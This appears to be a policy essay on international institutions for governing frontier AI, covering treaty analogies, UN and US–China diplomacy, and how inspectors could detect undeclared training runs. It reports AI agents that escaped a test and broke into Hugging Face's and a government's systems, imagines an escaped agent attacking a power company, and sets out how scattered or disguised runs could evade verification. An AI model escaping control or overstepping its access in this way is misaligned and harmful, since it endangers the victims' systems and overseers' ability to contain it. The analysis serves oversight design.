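| Pool the science | Experts from many countries summarise the evidence on risks | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, since 1988 | Climate data are mostly public, while AI companies keep much of the evidence to themselves |
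| Set standards | Common tests and containment rules | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), under a 1944 treaty | Engineers learned from decades of crashes, and AI has no such record |
| Inspect | Outsiders check what developers are training | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), since 1957 | Plutonium is scarce and radioactive, while anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them |
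| Respond to emergencies | Countries warn one another about escaped agents | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Detectors abroad pick up radiation, but an AI accident may leave no sign abroad |
| Share benefits | Countries that accept the rules get access to models and expertise | Help with peaceful nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | A reactor stays where it is, but a supplier can cut off a model overnight |

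The climate panel takes five to seven years to complete each full assessment, which is far too slow for AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the event.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes standards, which countries then turn into national law. It audits the national authorities and leaves them to inspect the airlines. A country can turn away aircraft whose home authority falls short of the standards, so an airline that wants to fly abroad needs a competent regulator at home. Countries accept this because their own airlines need to land elsewhere. An AI model can cross a border over the internet, without a landing that the other country could refuse.

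An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, because their companies build most frontier models. The popular comparison with nuclear inspections is misleading on this point. IAEA inspectors work mainly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China already had these weapons when countries negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they kept them and accept inspections only at sites they offer.

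The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better guide. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, so each side could count the other's missiles without learning how to build them.

Governments can also act quickly after a serious accident. They adopted the convention on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, but they had no comparable treaty on AI accidents nearly five months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

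Some scholars oppose giving all five jobs to one organisation. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, argues that a single agency could not deal effectively with issues as different as biometric surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the UN's divided members would make conflicting demands on it. It proposes that existing UN agencies start their own AI initiatives instead. That works for AI in aircraft or hospitals, which already have specialist agencies. But no existing agency is an obvious choice to handle AI agents that escape from a test and attack another company, so a new body with that narrow job would still be useful.

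### What experts and leaders ask for

The IDAIS statement, from scientists who met in Venice in 2024, proposes building an international body in stages. The body would first bring national safety authorities together and make sure that each country adopts a minimum set of measures, such as registering models. Later it would set standards for verification and use them to enforce safety rules. In the long run, states would create a regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe. The first stage is realistic because it mostly requires officials to share information, while the last would give foreigners a say over what a country's companies may build.

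The Venice scientists suggested enforcing the rules by making market access depend on compliance. For example, a developer that earned $50 billion a year, a quarter of it in countries that apply this rule, would lose $12.5 billion a year if it failed an audit. It would therefore willingly spend $100 million to pass.

The threat of losing market access is much weaker between the United States and China, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China. It would not affect a military programme, which has no customers, or a model whose weights people can download for free. A small country that acted alone would also lose the use of the models it shut out, though each country risks less when more of them act together. The head of the Future of Life Institute nevertheless wants every country to immediately exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre (2026),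 in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

In September's Call for Control, leaders described a possible institution that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland.

The third function is the hardest to use because no government has agreed on the thresholds, so nobody would know when to call the meeting. Ministers would also have to meet quickly. In July, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems three days after they got back online, so a body that needed a month to assemble ministers would meet too late to intervene.

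### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with working enforcement. In early December they had no such agreement.

The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, also suggests a more modest result for the year. This could be either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement in which ministers from willing countries launch talks on a treaty. The Call for Control and the Paris Call do neither. A resolution is still possible in principle, because no country has a veto in the Assembly, but it would only open negotiations and would not enforce any red lines.

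Even fast treaties take longer than the campaign allowed. Canada challenged other governments to ban landmines in October 1996, and a treaty was signed 14 months later. That treaty banned an object that everyone could recognise, and the United States, Russia and China did not join. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, took more than a decade to negotiate. It has worked well since then. According to the campaign, its inspectorate has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, totalling more than 72,000 tonnes.

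The organisers have had more success with preparation. They have spoken to diplomats from over 20 countries and held six workshops in five countries, but the diplomats still have no draft treaty to negotiate.

### What a large training run reveals

A treaty that limits training needs a way to find a run that nobody declared. Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

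10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

A site with that many chips leaves three kinds of clue.

| Clue | What inspectors might see | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 40 megawatts, enough for over 30,000 American homes | What the chips are computing |
| Chip sales | About 3,600 servers, with chips worth $725 million at $25,000 each | Where resold chips went |
| Network traffic | Very little data going in or out | Whether a quiet site is training AI or forecasting the weather |

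The estimate allows 1.4 kilowatts of power per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling. Satellites can spot the cooling equipment, and the electricity company knows how much power the site uses. But the International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 47 gigawatts, which is more than a thousand times this site's use. Power use can therefore help confirm a suspicion about a site, but it can't single out one site among so many.

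**Chip sales.** Chips are easier to track because very few factories make the most advanced ones, most of them in Taiwan. Inspectors could count chips as they leave, as they once counted missiles at Votkinsk, and record each serial number. After that, smuggling is the main problem. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia processors had reached China in three months, roughly what this site would need. A register would also have to be very accurate. If a country has two million chips, a register that misses 2% misses 40,000, more than enough for the whole run. China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to factories there too.

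**Network traffic.** A site that answers customers' questions sends out data all day, but a training site can run with almost no network traffic. If the model has 400 billion weights, the run would use about 42 trillion tokens of text. At four bytes a token, that is roughly 170 terabytes, which someone could carry into the building on a few hard drives.

After finding the site, inspectors still need to know what the chips did. The developer could keep a detailed log of the training run, divided into 10,000 segments, and inspectors could pick 60 at random and repeat the calculations. If 5% of the log is false, the chance that all 60 segments are genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors would catch the developer about 95% of the time while repeating less than 1% of the work. But 5% of this run is 5 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a second, smaller model. To have the same chance of catching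 a developer who has falsified only 0.5% of the log, inspectors would have to check about 600 segments.

Repeating the calculations exposes the developer's training data and weights. To keep these private, inspectors could use a sealed computer inside the building that reports only whether the results match. IDAIS calls for research on such "privacy-preserving" methods and wants them to cover more than training runs, so that a state could also check a developer's test results and whether the safeguards in its safety case exist.

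The Venice scientists also suggested building verification into the chips. A chip could keep a signed record of its use, for example, or stop working unless its owner regularly renews a licence. Such features could replace many visits, but chips already in use lack them, and an owner with physical access may be able to disable them. Buyers may also distrust them, and a country would be reluctant to accept any mechanism that lets a foreign government switch off its chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in chips it sold there. Nvidia denied that they existed.

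This research needs funding from more than one country, because neither side will trust equipment that only the other has tested. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a version of the Venice statement that sets a funding target of a third of AI research and development, but the statement's final text gives no figure.

### How small and scattered runs escape

The government in the example could split its 29,000 chips between 30 buildings. Each would have just under 1,000 chips and use about 1.4 megawatts, as much as an ordinary small data centre. The connections between sites used to be the weakness of this plan, because chips training one model have to keep exchanging updates.

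With 400 billion weights at two bytes each, one full update is 800 gigabytes. If the sites exchange updates every ten seconds, each needs a connection of about 640 gigabits a second, which is expensive and conspicuous. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method for training small models with about 500 times less communication. With the same reduction, each site would need about 1.3 gigabits a second, which many offices have.

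Developers have not shown that training on scattered chips works at the frontier. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on machines across three continents, but the run used about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1,600 times fewer than the example. A frontier run on scattered chips would probably be slower and less efficient today, but inspectors can't count on that remaining true.

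Better algorithms cause a similar problem. If a developer learns to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, it needs only 2,900 chips and four megawatts. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, by contrast, changes little from year to year. The threshold in an AI treaty would have to fall as methods improved, and inspectors would have more and smaller sites to watch.

Verification problems would affect the strictest proposals most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the view that even a 10% chance of extinction demands a government response, and proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence. Verifying such a treaty would mean looking for small training runs as well as large ones, such as a run of 10²⁴ operations, which needs only 290 chips for 100 days.

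A ban on automated AI research would be even harder to verify, because AI agents doing research run a finished model and may not train a new one. The chips they run on would look much like chips serving customers, except that they would have no outside traffic. Inspectors would need the agents' records or help from the company's staff.

Despite these gaps, verification could support an agreement to slow the largest training runs for a few years, though it would be much less able to support a permanent ban. A large, efficient run is still the quickest way to build a frontier model, and it is the kind inspectors are most likely to find. If they visited every large site once a month, they would have about three chances to catch a 100-day run. Anyone who spread the work across many sites to avoid detection would also need many people to keep the secret.

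### The UN's panel, dialogue and Security Council

The UN already does the first of the five jobs through its scientific panel, whose members investigate and report but cannot give orders. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all member states discuss the subject. It met in Geneva in July and is due to meet in New York in 2027. The red lines campaign had wanted the Geneva meeting to produce a document defining red lines. Two months later, the campaigners were still asking governments to begin negotiations.

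AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in September's UN General Assembly debate, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (de Mooij, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework" with independent oversight, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (China Daily, 2026).

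At a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations. The Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to The Next Web's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). France called the meeting and invited Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

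All four guests wanted countries to share information about AI incidents, but they differed on the details that Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident, as well as international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast reporting and secure channels through which governments and the operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other about new weaknesses.
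- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that affect global security. He also wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their agents did. He also warned against fear-based stories about AI and against concentrating the technology in a few companies or countries.

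Delangue's proposal would help investigators most, since Hugging Face had to reconstruct an attack from its own logs. It would also be the hardest for companies to accept, because a full record can expose trade secrets and give attackers new methods.

On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, de Mooij reported. An international reporting system is meant for cases like this, where the developer is in one country and the victim is the government of another.

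The UN Security Council could make incident reporting compulsory, just as in 2004 it required every country to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But any of its five permanent members can veto such a resolution, and at least two seem unlikely to support one. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Russia's deputy ambassador said each country should decide on its own controls, Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported.

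Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". That seems about right. The UN can publish evidence that governments would prefer to ignore and let small countries voice their views, but it can't inspect an American or Chinese developer unless that country's government agrees.

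### The network of AI safety institutes

Officials who test models have their own international network. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name.

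The network's members have tested the same models together to find out whether their methods agree. A common threshold means little if two institutes get different results because one gave the model better tools. This joint testing makes the network the closest equivalent to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for AI tests. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests that the network could help verify compliance.

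The network of institutes has two large weaknesses. China is not a member, so the Chinese government may disregard a test that satisfies every country in the network. The institutes also depend on governments and companies for access. This autumn, for example, the White House delayed Britain's early tests of American models, even though both countries belong to the network.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

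BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes a split between the United States and China over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. China Daily reported that Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his government would take no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. But his officials were already talking to China about how the two governments could notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security.

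Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for incidents after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week. The Trump administration evidently objects more to global institutions than to AI agreements in general.

An incident channel is a modest measure, but it could prevent a disaster. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese developer and breaks into an American power company. American officials might reasonably take it for a military attack. If the Chinese government quickly told them it was an accident and gave technical details that American investigators could check, that could stop them from retaliating. But a government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel is useful only if developers detect accidents faster than OpenAI did in July and report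 them quickly to their own governments.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The results are harder to establish because the two sides described them differently and never put the most important point in writing.

| Point | Who reported it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The countries need "joint guardrails" | Trump | Any detail of what they are |
| They should keep AI "always under human control" | China's account | A definition of control, and a way to check it |
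| Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | A written statement from either government |

Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports the first two points in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports the third and notes that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

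An unwritten promise can still matter if both leaders mean it, but it gives their officials no text to apply. "Military decisions" could mean launching nuclear weapons, which the two countries had already agreed to leave to people, or could include choosing a drone's target. A soldier might approve each strike, or approve a whole mission and let the drone pick its targets. These differences already matter on the battlefield. Kentaro Toyama, who teaches information technology at the University of Michigan, told Borenstein and Peltz that a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians in August had seemingly used AI to decide on its own to attack.

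The two governments should begin by writing down a definition. Verification could come later, and would be very difficult for weapons, because a software update can change whether a drone needs human approval to operate.

### What China and other countries want

China has expressed more support for global rules than the United States has. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council that countries urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, and promoted Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation that summer, possibly based in Shanghai. At the 2026 meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, gave development and security equal weight.

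That position appeals to countries that want access to AI and feel that the United States is keeping it from them. China also gives up little by taking it while the United States blocks any global body. Letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would show that China was serious, but neither country has publicly offered to do that.

The EU already uses the market-access method on its own, since developers that sell general-purpose models there must follow the AI Act. The European Commission's president signed the Call for Control, so the EU also supports common standards. An international system based on the AI Act would save European officials work and spare companies from meeting two sets of rules. The United States would probably see such a system as a European attempt to regulate American companies.

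Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 to broker a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The G20 is small enough to negotiate, but its decisions are not legally binding. It also works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken the text.

Countries without frontier developers worry that AI built elsewhere will harm them and that they will be left without its benefits. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused technology companies of bypassing the UN in "a race with no ethical boundaries". The Call for Control, whose signatories include Kenya and South Africa, asks for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A country that can't test a model has to trust what the developer or a foreign government says about it.

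These two aims can conflict. Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and AI models. That would leave fewer countries dependent on American or Chinese companies, but inspectors would have many more sites to watch.

Sharing benefits also raises a problem of trust. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that even an agreement made in good faith, perhaps after a crisis, would need intrusive monitoring of how states use their AI agents, and that promises to share benefits would be hard to enforce over time. A country that gave up its own frontier programme in return for access could lose that access at the next change of government. The American restrictions of June 2026, which cut off foreigners from the best models, will make such promises harder to believe. Spreading the models across computers in several countries would make the promises harder to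 break, but would also give thieves more places to steal the models.

### Routes to a binding agreement

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue that AI companies' own warnings make urgent international legal efforts necessary. Governments can pursue these efforts in several ways.

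Governments could start with existing law. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory to violate other states' rights. A government that knew a developer's AI agents kept escaping, and did nothing, might be in breach of that duty. The General Assembly could ask the court what the duty requires for AI, as it did for climate change. The climate opinion took more than two years and is not binding, though other courts can cite it.

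*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines a framework convention, a treaty whose members accept general obligations first and add detailed rules later in protocols. This suits a technology that changes quickly, because governments could join before they had agreed on exact thresholds. The method has a mixed record. Countries signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and, two years later, a protocol limiting the chemicals that destroy it. They signed a climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emissions cuts did not take effect until 2005.

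As in the ozone case, only a few companies make the product. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas frontier AI developers have no obvious replacement for more capable models. An AI protocol might therefore take much longer than two years.

*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* favours narrow agreements on separate problems, starting with armed conflict and autonomous weapons. Narrow agreements give countries less to argue about and let them copy methods that worked before. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is another candidate, since almost no government would openly defend the practice. The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning, however, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

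One binding AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries do not have to apply it to national security activities, and it largely exempts research on systems not yet made available for use. It would therefore have done little about OpenAI's tests in July, though its members could use it as a model for the legal side of a stricter treaty.

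Willing countries could also go ahead without the largest powers, as they did with landmines. Their treaty would not bind the United States or China, but members could refuse to let a company sell its models in their countries unless it accepted independent tests and reported incidents. That threat would carry some weight if large countries such as Germany, Canada and Australia joined. The treaty would still not affect governments' own secret programmes, and only the United States and China can offer to let each other inspect theirs.
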